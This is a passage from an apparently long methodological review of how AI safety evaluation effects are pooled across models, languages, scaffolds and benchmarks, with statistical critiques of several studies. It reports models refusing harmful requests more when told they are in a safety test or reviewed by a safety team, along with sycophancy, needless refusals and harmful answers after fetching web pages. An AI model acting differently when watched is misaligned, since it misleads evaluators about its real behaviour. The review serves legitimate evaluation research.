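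These results suggest that the instruction's effect on Llama depends on the language, but the explanations for this are much weaker. Fukui sorted the languages by the sign of the change and reported that the two groups separated completely (*p* < 0.001), but sorting any set of positive and negative numbers by sign would separate them completely. A later test, planned before the second stage of data collection, found that the index responded differently in the two groups (*p* = 0.0003), but in the group where the index had risen, the average slope was close to zero and not significant. If this test included the runs that had defined the groups, as the study's main regression did, its *p*-value is also too small.

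The groups differed clearly only in the amount of text marked as private thought. Sexual and protective content did not differ significantly, so it is unclear how much harm a rise in the index represents.

Fukui also looked for a cultural explanation. Individualism, the feature used to choose the languages, did not predict the direction of the effect. A measure of how readily a society accepts unequal power correlated at 0.47 (*p* = 0.064) with the instruction's effect on a second index, called dissociation. Fukui counted this as support because the plan required only a correlation above 0.3. With 16 unrelated pairs, a correlation above 0.3 would occur by chance about 13% of the time. The plan also included this measure only because it had already done well in the first stage.

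#### Two more models

In the last study, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B ran the same simulation, with ten runs per condition.

| Model | English, *g* | Japanese, *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The index fell in English in all three models, although the Qwen result alone is not significant. In Japanese it rose only in Llama, and Fukui concludes that the reversal is specific to that model. This conclusion also needs a direct test of whether the three Japanese effects differ. Using approximate standard errors, Q for these effects is about 5.1 with 2 degrees of freedom (*p* = 0.08), so the reversal may be specific to Llama or may be partly or wholly due to chance.

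The study could easily have missed a real reversal, because ten runs per condition would detect an effect of 0.77 only a little over a third of the time. The instruction also failed to increase protective language by the required 20% in either of the two new models, so they may not have effectively received the same treatment.

Fukui's data therefore support a benefit in English in this simulation and a response in Llama that varies by language. They do not show that safety instructions generally backfire in Japanese. A preregistered replication with the Japanese increase as its one main hypothesis could settle the narrower claim about Llama. It would need about 28 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.77. Initial estimates of striking effects tend to be too large, so 64 runs per condition, enough to detect an effect of 0.5, would be safer. Researchers would need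 many more models in which the instruction demonstrably works, and Japanese readers to judge the conversations, to learn whether the reversal extends beyond Llama.

### Harmful answers from small and closed models

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested how ten models that can fetch web pages respond to 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages. Each request came with a link to a page that would help fulfil it. A model could decline to fetch the page, or fetch it and then either refuse or give a harmful answer.

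At the first decision, every model fetched the page more often than in English when averaged over the six languages, and the overall rate rose from 46.9% to 67.4%. The models changed in opposite directions only at the second decision. Across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the share of harmful answers after fetching rose by an average of 2.4 points. This average combines a rise of 14.2 points in four closed models, a rise of 6.8 in two open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, and a fall of 11.6 in four open models with 3 to 14 billion.

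Part of such a change could come from models fetching pages for different requests in different languages. The next table therefore gives the change from English, in percentage points, only for requests where a model fetched the page in both languages.

| Language | Closed models | Models of 3–14 billion parameters (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +22.2 | −2.6 (−8.5 to +3.4) |
| Hindi | +19.4 | −5.8 (−11.9 to +0.3) |
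| Igbo | +39.1 | −12.3 (−19.2 to −5.2) |
| Swahili | +29.0 | −6.7 (−12.9 to −0.6) |
| Lao | +25.1 | −22.0 (−28.1 to −15.8) |
| Haitian Creole | +21.0 | −11.1 (−17.5 to −4.7) |

After correction for multiple tests, all six increases in the closed models are significant, but only the falls in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole are significant in the small models. The small models' falls in Igbo and Swahili are only 5.6 points apart and their intervals overlap widely, so these results don't show that small models behave differently in the two languages. The difference between closed and small models is much clearer, at least 24 points and about six standard errors in every language.

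Those standard errors reflect only uncertainty about the requests, so a test of whether small and closed models differ in general has to treat each model as one observation. Averaged over the six languages, without matching the requests, harm changed by −19, −17, −9 and +7 points in the small models and by +31, +22, +18 and −5 points in the closed ones. Llama-3.1-8B was the only small model in which harm rose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only closed model in which it fell. There are 70 ways to divide these eight models into two labelled groups of four, and four of them give a difference at least this large in either direction, so *p* is 0.06.

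Nawal and colleagues also tested three models outside the main panel. Harm fell by 11 points in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 18 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, both small models. Adding these two lowers the *p*-value to about 0.01. The third, the closed model o4-mini, fetched only five pages in English, too few for a useful baseline.

#### Size, access or comprehension

Access to the weights is unlikely to be the cause. On the matched requests, the two open models of 27 to 31 billion parameters together gave significantly more harmful answers in five of the six languages, although most of this increase came from Qwen-3.5-27B. Nawal and colleagues use size and access only to name the groups, and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of size, training, filtering and access.

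A better-supported explanation is that small models often fail to understand the request. When asked to summarise the goals of the harmful requests, the small models succeeded for 99.2% of those in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four languages with less text online. In those languages, unusable answers rose from an estimated 8.2% to 22.0% of all scored answers, while refusals stayed near 25%. The fall in harm is therefore due more to the models' lower competence than to greater caution.

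Comprehension has an advantage over model size as an explanation because it varies between requests within the same model. In the four languages, harm changed little on requests the small models understood (67.9% to 71.0%) and fell on those they did not (63.8% to 53.7%). These figures exclude requests to reproduce copyrighted text. With those included, harm also fell on understood requests (79.8% to 69.4%), so comprehension cannot explain everything. Nawal and colleagues measured comprehension in a separate test and call its link with harm observational.

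A single model can also produce what looks like a group effect. In another experiment, the researchers kept the request in English, gave the models translated pages and told them which language to answer in. Requiring Igbo or Swahili instead of English reduced harm in the small models by 13.3 points. Without Qwen-2.5-3B, the estimated change was an increase of 1.7 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +7.6.

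The study gives strong evidence of opposite effects in the tested groups and moderate evidence that comprehension explains part of the difference. A preregistered replication could measure comprehension first and use it to predict whether harm will rise or fall for each new model and language. It should include small models with good language skills and larger ones with poor skills, so that size and comprehension are not correlated. It would also need native speakers to label answers in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, which Nawal and colleagues checked only with automated methods.

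## A large test case: scaffolds and measured safety in six models

AI developers often deploy a model inside a scaffold, a program that splits tasks, calls tools or feeds the model's outputs back to it, but most safety benchmarks test the model alone. David Gringras, a public health student at Harvard, analysed 60,112 responses to measure how three scaffolds change the safety scores of six models on four benchmarks. In the pooled results, two of the scaffolds passed a formal test for having no meaningful effect. But with one of those two, three models' scores changed by nearly twice the amount the test allows.

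### The design

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each one answered the same 2,617 prompts directly and inside each scaffold:

- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and used a tool in about a quarter of cases.
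- In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a second copy of it criticises the draft for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately, and then combines the results. Only the last step sees the original question again.

The benchmarks define a safe response in different ways.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as safe |
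|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The correct answer, which is "unknown" if the passage leaves the question open |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true answer |
| Sycophancy | 500 | The answer that resists the user's stated opinion |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | Answering 375 harmless prompts and refusing 125 harmful ones |

The first three are multiple-choice, so a program could score them. Gemini 3 Flash judged the fourth.

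Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, but later added Mistral and replaced the planned regression. The study dropped 2,696 of the 62,808 responses. Most of the dropped responses were Gemini's 2,000 answers on sycophancy, which came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the study has no sycophancy data for Gemini. Gringras described a first version of the study in a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The October 2026 version corrects several of the post's figures.

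The scaffolds are simple defaults, not commercial products, and Gringras cautions that a ReAct agent with real search tools might behave differently. The benchmarks measure stand-ins for safety, such as bias and truthfulness, but not deception or dangerous capabilities.

### Pooled and separate effects

The main regression is

log odds of a safe response = (one value for each model) + (one value for each benchmark) + (one effect for each scaffold).

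It assumes, like the main-effects regression for Kannada, that each scaffold has the same odds ratio everywhere. The odds ratios were 0.96 for ReAct (interval 0.92 to 0.99), 0.95 for multi-agent (0.91 to 0.99) and 0.64 for map-reduce (0.61 to 0.68). The next table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Safe when called directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
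| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The 95% intervals for the pooled changes run from −1.2 to −0.2 for ReAct, −1.5 to −0.2 for multi-agent and −8.1 to −6.4 for map-reduce. The map-reduce figure describes GPT-5.2 and Mistral fairly well, but Opus and DeepSeek lost about twice as much, and Llama 4 and Gemini lost nothing. Gringras also expresses the map-reduce loss as a "number needed to harm" of 14, or one more unsafe response for every 14 queries. This hides the same differences, since the number would be between 6 and 7 for Opus and DeepSeek and has no meaning for Llama 4 and Gemini.

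When called directly, Gemini appears to be the safest model only because it has no score on sycophancy, by far the hardest of the four benchmarks. Without that benchmark, Opus would have scored about 94%.

An interaction test strongly rejects the assumption that each scaffold affects all models equally (chi-squared 493.2 with 15 degrees of freedom, *p* below 10⁻⁹⁴), and still rejects it when either Opus or GPT-5.2 is excluded. For the multi-agent scaffold, a Gail–Simon test with simple unpaired standard errors gives a statistic of 9.1 (*p* = 0.03), above the critical value of 7.48 for six models. This is moderate evidence that the scaffold makes some models safer and others less safe.

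### Equivalence testing

A non-significant result can mean that there is no meaningful effect, or that the data are too noisy to detect one (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*). An equivalence test tries to separate these possibilities. The researcher first chooses a margin, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) advises basing on the smallest effect of interest. Gringras chose 2 points in either direction, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

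The usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The first test has the null hypothesis that the true effect is −2 points or lower, and the second that it is +2 or higher. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval fits entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

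The multi-agent effect has a 90% interval from −1.37 to −0.28, so it passes the equivalence test. ReAct also passes, with an interval from −1.19 to −0.30. Both effects are also statistically significant, because a large study can show that an effect is real even when it is too small to matter. The pooled Kannada result of −2.6 points was not significant, but it would fail an equivalence test with this margin because its naive 90% interval runs from −6.1 to +0.9.

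The multi-agent result establishes equivalence only for the average over these models and benchmarks. GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 points and Llama 4 gained 3.8. These changes are outside the equivalence margin, so their confidence intervals cannot fit inside it, and none of the three models could pass an equivalence test on its own. With simple unpaired intervals, only Gemini would pass (−1.8 to +1.4). DeepSeek and Opus have estimates inside the margin and might pass with a paired analysis. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras acknowledges that "the aggregate equivalence here is misleading".

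The result also doesn't extend to other models. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the prompts while keeping the same six models, which is the fixed-effects view. If the six are instead a sample from a wider population, the 90% intervals for the average effect are about −3.2 to +1.6 for multi-agent and about −2.4 to +0.9 for ReAct, and neither fits within the margin.

Testing equivalence separately for each model takes many prompts. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) explains that the number depends on how often the outcome switches between the two conditions and grows without limit as the true difference approaches the equivalence margin. Outside the sycophancy benchmark, 14.8% of outcomes switched between direct calls and scaffolds. At that rate, a model with no net change would need about 3,200 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of ±2 points, somewhat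 more than the 2,617 in this study. Pooling the six models makes the test much easier to pass, but it then tests the average difference across models rather than the difference in each one.

Drug regulators have faced this problem with generic drugs, which they approve partly by testing whether the body absorbs them like the original. According to *Bioequivalence*, a history of these tests, the statisticians Anderson and Hauck pointed out in the early 1990s that the standard test showed only that two products were similar on average, not that an individual patient could safely switch between them. The US regulator adopted a concept of individual bioequivalence in 2001 guidance, but regulators have made limited use of it. One difficulty, according to *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, is that the criterion for individual bioequivalence combines differences in averages and in variability into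 a single statistic, where they can offset each other.

A company that puts GPT-5.2 into a multi-agent scaffold is in the position of the individual patient, because it can learn little about the model it uses from the average over six models.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

Map-reduce on the sycophancy benchmark is the sharpest case of cancellation. The table shows how often each model resisted the user's opinion, with unpaired intervals as in the Kannada table.

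| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 (+13.9 to +23.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 (−2.9 to +9.5) |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 (−4.6 to +7.0) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 (−10.0 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 (−22.8 to −10.8) |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The pooled change is far from significant, yet two models moved by more than 15 points in opposite directions on the same 500 items. The interaction test statistic for this benchmark across all three scaffolds is 183.9 with 12 degrees of freedom. The Gail–Simon statistic for map-reduce is about 32, against a critical value of 6.50 for five models, so chance does not plausibly explain the opposite directions.

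A random-effects model for these five changes gives a tau of about 13 points. The prediction interval for a sixth model runs from −40 to +41 points, so these results barely help predict how another model would respond.

The pooled figure also depends heavily on which models it includes. In the first version, which included the Gemini answers, all three scaffolds raised the average resistance to sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points. After Gringras removed those answers and made some smaller corrections, the average gain fell to 0.3 points for ReAct and 0.4 for map-reduce, while multi-agent stayed at 2.1. The results for Opus and Llama 4 did not change.

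Unreadable answers could account for part of the fall in Opus. The main analysis counts a response as unsafe if the program cannot find an answer in it. Across the three multiple-choice benchmarks, this happened in 5.7% of Opus's map-reduce responses and 0.3% of its direct ones. In the extreme case, where all the unreadable map-reduce responses were on sycophancy items, excluding them would shrink the fall from 16.8 points to about 7, and the evidence for opposite directions would be borderline. If they were spread evenly over the three benchmarks, excluding them would still leave a fall of about 15 points.

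### Cancellation between benchmarks

The pooled safety rates average over benchmarks as well as models, so opposite effects on different benchmarks can also cancel out. The next table shows each scaffold's effect by benchmark, using only prompts that a model answered in both conditions. The last column gives the average effect with every benchmark weighted equally.

| Scaffold | BBQ | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy | XSTest and OR-Bench | Pooled | Equal average |
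|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −5.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Multi-agent | −7.6 | +4.1 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Map-reduce | −8.3 | −19.3 | +0.2 | +6.7 | −7.3 | −5.2 |

The multi-agent scaffold's pooled effect of −0.8 points passed the equivalence test, but it combines a large loss on BBQ with gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. Tested on each benchmark separately, this scaffold passes only on the combined XSTest and OR-Bench benchmark. ReAct passes on BBQ, TruthfulQA and sycophancy but not on XSTest and OR-Bench. Map-reduce passes on none, although it comes close on sycophancy, with a 90% interval from −1.5 to +2.1. The test for an interaction between scaffold and benchmark gives a statistic of 938.0 with 9 degrees of freedom.

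The pooled effect also depends on how many prompts each benchmark contains. If BBQ had 1,600 prompts instead of 800 and the effect on each model stayed the same, the pooled multi-agent effect would be −2.4 points and the scaffold would fail the equivalence test.

A safe response on a given benchmark means the same thing for every model, so pooling across models at least uses a common unit, but the unit differs between benchmarks. A point on TruthfulQA is a correct answer to a factual question, while a point on OR-Bench is a harmless request answered. Gringras therefore treats the results by benchmark as primary and the pooled rate as a summary index. The data don't determine how to weigh these points against each other, so anyone who uses the index has to decide whether one more truthful answer makes up for one more biased one.

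Effects also partly cancel within a benchmark. Half of the BBQ passages contain the answer and half leave it open. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contain the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those that leave it open. A critic that pushes models towards "unknown", whether or not that answer is correct, would produce this pattern.

On XSTest and OR-Bench, three-quarters of the prompts are harmless, so a model can score higher by refusing less. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2's needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. The pooled gain of 6.7 points would reassure a reader who takes "safety" to mean refusing harmful requests, even though Llama 4 got worse at that.

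This benchmark also has the least certain scores. Opus agreed with most of Gemini 3 Flash's judgments (kappa 0.86), but GPT-5.2 agreed much less in a sample of about 50 mostly long responses (0.49). The study excluded 378 of the 12,000 responses, mostly empty ones, and these were unevenly spread. As a result, the gain from map-reduce is 6.7 points when the comparison is limited to prompts answered in both conditions, but 8.4 points without that limit. An earlier version detected refusals by matching text patterns, which agreed poorly with the judge (kappa 0.35). For one exploratory measure in DeepSeek, pattern matching showed a decrease of 14.2 points, while the judge's scores showed an increase of 3.6.

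Opposite effects on individual prompts can also cancel out. On the study's control test of factual knowledge about AI, which was separate from the four safety benchmarks, map-reduce changed the outcome on 30.9% of items, but the net effect was only −0.8 points.

Gringras also calculated that the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold 0.5%. The scaffold's share is small partly because it is based on the average effect, after opposite effects have cancelled, and partly because most of the variation between single yes-or-no outcomes is unrelated to any of the factors. Scaffolds can still have large effects on a particular model's score. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's score rose by 9.7 points with the multi-agent scaffold and fell by 37.8 with map-reduce.

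### Missing answer options

Map-reduce may lower scores partly because it interferes with the test. When a model splits a multiple-choice question into sub-questions, it usually leaves out the answer options. In a sample of traced runs, option markers reached only 0 to 4% of the sub-questions. The last step still had the original question and its options, but it worked from answers the model had written without seeing those options. The scaffold's largest losses were on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which are both multiple-choice.

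Gringras first presented this as the main explanation. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* gives two pieces of evidence for it. In a variant of map-reduce that kept the options in every sub-question, the models recovered 40 to 89% of the lost points. A separate experiment presented the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Changing the format shifted safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, while changing the scaffold within either format made almost no difference. The post concludes that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding".

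The later version withdraws much of this. In the format experiment, every call included the full question with any options, so it could not measure what happens when a scaffold removes them. The two formats also used different scoring methods. The variant with options is more direct evidence, but it added an instruction to consider the options, which could have helped by itself. Gringras now says that these comparisons cannot show how much of the loss came from format and how much from worse reasoning.

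Another control makes extended reasoning an unlikely cause. On a set of 200 items, asking five models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points. Losing the options therefore probably explains a substantial part of the score drops on BBQ and TruthfulQA, though how much is unknown.

It is less clear whether this explains the opposite effects on sycophancy, because the variant with options did not include that benchmark. A related explanation may apply to four of the five models. When called directly, the five models scored between 11.0% and 49.0%, but with map-reduce, these four scored between 29.8% and 33.4%. If splitting the question weakens whatever normally makes one model more sycophantic than another, scores would converge, with high ones falling and low ones rising. GPT-5.2 does not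 fit this explanation, since it started at 42.5% and rose.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. Each sycophancy item describes a user, and the sub-questions sometimes repeated that user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted the user's view on 18.7% of items when the sub-questions repeated these details and 46.0% when they didn't. For Llama 4, the rates were 12.4% and 35.8%. Opus repeated the details on 50.4% of items and Llama 4 on 25.8%, which could help explain why Opus fared worse. But if Opus had repeated them as rarely as Llama 4 and its two resistance rates had stayed the same, its score would still have fallen by 10 points. The comparison is exploratory, and it sorts items by something the scaffold produced, so items with and without these details may differ in other ways.

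For a company that uses this exact scaffold with multiple-choice questions, the lower scores are real whatever their cause. The cause matters when judging whether map-reduce makes models less safe in general, because most real requests don't include answer options that could be lost.

Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy items, so the materials may have suited Opus unusually well or badly. Without Opus, the pooled map-reduce effect is −5.6 points instead of −7.3, and the small ReAct and multi-agent effects are no longer significant. Excluding Opus cannot show whether its own fall on sycophancy would recur with independently written items and software.

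### How reliable is one overall safety score?

If benchmarks disagree this much, an average over them may not be a dependable way to rank models. Gringras measured this with the generalizability coefficient, which comes from educational testing. It estimates how well scores from one set of test conditions would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable, as Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, puts it in a tutorial. The formula is

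*G* = (variance between models) / (variance between models + error variance).

The numerator is the variance of the models' true overall scores. The error variance covers everything that changes the models' relative positions when the conditions change. Here it is

(model-by-scaffold variance)/4 + (model-by-benchmark variance)/4 + (remaining variance)/16,

because each model's score averages over four ways of running it, including direct calls, and four benchmarks. A coefficient of 1 would mean that any other set of benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models in the same way. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the ranking reflects only the set that the researcher happened to choose.

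The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The variance between models is about 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 points in their true overall scores. The formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 points for the error. Differences between the models' averages are therefore smaller than the shifts expected from choosing other benchmarks. Most of the error comes from the model-by-benchmark term, meaning that models rank differently on different benchmarks.

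The interval is so wide because the calculation used only five models, leaving out Gemini because it was missing a benchmark. With normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from five values runs from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reports the same difficulty in a study of AI judges, where the uncertainty in the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate even with 42 systems. In the simulated example Kishore uses, the variance between three models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

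With an interval from 0 to 0.879, the overall score could be useless or good, since 0.8 is a conventional threshold for reliability. The coefficient was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the resampled datasets. The study therefore cannot establish whether overall safety scores are reliable, and Gringras argues that this is reason enough not to base a deployment decision on one.

The first version made the stronger claim that no overall score could reach "non-zero measurement reliability", based on an estimated coefficient of 0.000 with an interval up to 0.752. The corrected data do not support that claim. The estimate also depends on the choice of benchmarks and method. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini despite its missing data. The intervals for these estimates all start at zero and extend to nearly 0.9.

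The coefficient treats the four benchmarks as a sample from a larger collection of possible safety tests. For someone who cares only about these four, the differences between them are part of what the score measures. Kishore explains that treating the benchmarks as a fixed set moves the corresponding interaction from the error term to the numerator, which would make the coefficient here much higher.

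More prompts per benchmark would not help much, because the model-by-benchmark variance is divided by the number of benchmarks, not the number of prompts. Anand found a similar limit for tests scored by a single AI judge, where adding prompts cannot remove disagreements between judges about which systems are better. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51. On the same estimates, reaching 0.8 would take roughly 45 benchmarks. Confirming that value would also require more models, to narrow the interval.

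## When a pooled effect is a fair summary, and how to report it

Whether a pooled effect is a fair summary depends on the decision it will inform. A developer about to offer Qwen3-32B to Kannada speakers needs only that model's effect. A regulator deciding whether English safety tests are enough for every model needs the spread of effects and the worst case, because one clear exception shows that they are not enough. Someone estimating how much harmful help people will get in Kannada needs an average, because harm adds up across models.

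The worst model's measured effect tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. If all four models had a true effect of −2.6 points, the lowest measured effect would average about −7, or about −11 with 30 models. Qwen3-32B's result is well below that, but in a large panel a regulator should retest the worst model before relying on its figure.

### Equal weights and usage weights

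Estimating total harm requires weighting each model by the number of harmful requests it receives. The usage shares in this example are invented.

| Model | Effect of Kannada, points | Equal share | Contribution | Share of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | +21.1 | 25% | +5.3 | 60% | +12.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −17.1 | 25% | −4.3 | 10% | −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −10.1 | 25% | −2.5 | 10% | −1.0 |
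| Sarvam-M | −4.5 | 25% | −1.1 | 20% | −0.9 |
| Average | | | −2.6 | | +9.0 |

With equal weights, the models fail to refuse 26 more of every 1,000 harmful requests in Kannada than in English, but with the usage weights they fail to refuse 90 fewer. The interval for the usage-weighted average is 43 to 138 fewer, so the difference would be statistically significant. The sign of the average depends mainly on Gemma's share of the requests. If the other three models split the remaining requests equally, the average is zero when Gemma receives exactly a third.

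A usage-weighted average should weight each model by its share of harmful requests in Kannada, which may differ a lot from its share of users or revenue. These shares can also change with the models' behaviour, because a person whom Gemma refuses can try Qwen3-32B. The average therefore predicts total harm only if people keep using the same models and each unrefused request does about the same harm.

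Precision weights and Mantel–Haenszel weights match none of these decisions. Stevens (2026), in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects*, makes a related criticism of the fixed-effects (plural) approach, which is that the variances of the studies reviewers happen to find define the estimand, so nobody can specify it in the protocol. In a simulation, the method's confidence intervals did not account for this dependence on the studies found. The criticism applies to the precision-weighted Kannada average, whose weights depend on how often each model refused, but not to weights that researchers fix in advance. Rice and colleagues, who defend the fixed-effects approach, note that reweighting an estimate to reflect another population is straightforward.

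### Do opposite directions rule out pooling?

The argument against pooling opposite effects is that a summary should describe the things it summarises, that an average of increases and decreases describes none of them, and that readers will apply the average to individual models anyway. Deeks and colleagues are somewhat sympathetic to this argument. They list not doing a meta-analysis as one option when results vary considerably, especially when they differ in direction. They also warn that a common-effect estimate may describe an effect that doesn't exist in any population.

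An average can still be useful when it doesn't describe any one model. The average of +9.0 points in the example matches none of the four effects, but it correctly gives the change in the total number of refusals. A summary needs to describe each model if it is used for advice about single models, but not if it is used to report a total.

Estimates for single models are noisy, so it may also be unclear whether the true effects have opposite signs. Garg and colleagues compared two cues that both told the model its responses were being logged. One gave service quality as the reason, and the other said that an AI safety team would review the responses. Mentioning the safety team raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, but only four of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. Pooling the 24 combinations gave a clear result,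 an average increase of 4.6 points with an interval from 3.6 to 5.7.

Pooling helps most when the noise in each estimate is large compared with the real differences between effects. A model's own estimate is typically off by its standard error, while the average is off by roughly tau as an estimate for a single model. For the two logging cues, both are about 2 points, so the average is about as accurate for any one combination as that combination's own measurement. For Kannada against English, tau is 17 points and a typical standard error is about 4, so each model's own result is far more accurate than the average. With effects that different, about 12 prompts in each language would make a model's own estimate as accurate as the average.

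Deeks and colleagues mention, as an argument for relying on the overall effect, that true reversals are rare in medicine. That argument is weaker for AI models, given the Kannada and sycophancy tests. *What am I missing and what will this paper likely lead researchers* (2017), a reply to Rice and colleagues on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, instead favours informative priors for how much effects vary, which is reasonable when earlier evaluations supply such a prior.

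If a report replaces the average with a full list of results, readers can pick the ones they like, so a developer can quote the model that improved and a critic the one that got worse. Analysts can also be selective when they choose the models and weights for an average, and readers are less likely to notice. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, listed 29 choices open to the analyst and planned to repeat the main analysis under 18 combinations of three of them: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to treat unreadable answers. Showing all the results and specifying the main analysis in advance limits both kinds of selection.

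The premise about readers is the hardest to rebut. A scaffold that passes an equivalence test on average sounds safe for every model, even if some models' results moved by nearly 4 points, and a footnote won't correct that impression for readers who skip it. Effects in opposite directions are therefore a good reason not to present an average alone or as the typical effect, but researchers can still calculate one.

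Medical reviewers treat differences in direction as more serious than differences in size. *GRADE guidelines*, part of a widely used system for rating medical evidence, recommends lowering the rating when study results differ widely for unexplained reasons, particularly if some studies suggest substantial benefit and others suggest no effect or harm.

### A pooled effect that holds up

Garg and colleagues' main result is a good example of a fair pooled effect. Telling models openly that they were in a safety test raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 points on average. The increase was significant in 23 of them. The exception was Gemma in Telugu, where the refusal rate was already 91.5% under the plain cue and rose by only 2.5 points.

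Every effect in this average is positive, so no choice of weights could make the average negative. The smallest effect is 2.5 points and the largest, for Qwen3-32B in Kannada, is 25.1. Averaged over languages, the increase was 10.5 points for Gemma, 10.6 for Sarvam-M, 15.7 for Qwen2.5-72B and 18.4 for Qwen3-32B. The standard deviation of the effects across the 24 combinations is a little over 5 points after allowing for sampling error.

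Again, whether that variation matters depends on the decision. Deeks and colleagues suggest that presenting only the overall result may be better if the differences between subgroups would not lead to different recommendations. Here, an evaluator should expect each of these models to refuse fewer harmful requests in ordinary use than in an obvious test, but would need a model's own figure to correct its test score for the difference.

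The result also holds with a different judge. On a subset of 7,200 responses, the average increase was 16.2 points with the main AI judge and 13.7 with the second. It is less certain how far the result extends to other models. If the four models are treated as a sample of a larger group, the interval for the mean runs from about +7.5 to +20 points, and a prediction interval for a fifth model just reaches zero.

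The cue also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 3.9 points on average. For Gemma in Telugu, refusals rose more for harmless requests (4.0 points) than for harmful ones (2.5). The 13.8-point figure fairly summarizes the cue's effect on refusals of harmful requests, but it would be misleading to say that the cue makes models 13.8 points safer.

Rice and colleagues discuss a similar case from genetics, in which six studies estimated how blood pressure changes with each extra copy of a gene variant. All six found a decrease, ranging from 0.13 to 0.96 mmHg, with a weighted average of 0.45 mmHg.

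### What to report

An evaluation that pools an effect over several models should report eight things, shown here for the Kannada comparison.

| Item | Kannada against English |
|---|---|
| Estimand and weights | Average change in refusals for these four models and 199 requests, with equal weights |
| Each model's effect with its interval | Forest plot below |
| Tau in readable units | 17 percentage points |
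| Prediction interval, where defensible | Left out, because there are only four models from three families |
| Test for opposite directions | Gail–Simon test, *p* = 0.00004 |
| Results leaving out each model in turn | From −10.6 to +2.2 points |
| Preregistered subgroups | Any explanation of Gemma's increase is exploratory |
| Data for each item | Every response with its label |

**Estimand and weights.** The worked example shows why researchers need to state the weights, ideally before they see the results. They also need to say what the interval covers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biology research prompts and found that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The interval was 14.6 to 30.3 with responses grouped by prompt, but 5.7 to 77.6 with responses grouped by model. A claim about how providers'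 models behave in general needs the wider interval.

**Each model's effect.** A forest plot shows all the effects at once. Each row has a mark at the estimate and a horizontal line for the 95% interval, and a vertical line marks no effect. Here is one for Kannada, in percentage points:

```
                -30            0            +30
Gemma-3-27B                    |      ----o---
Qwen3-32B         ----o-----   |
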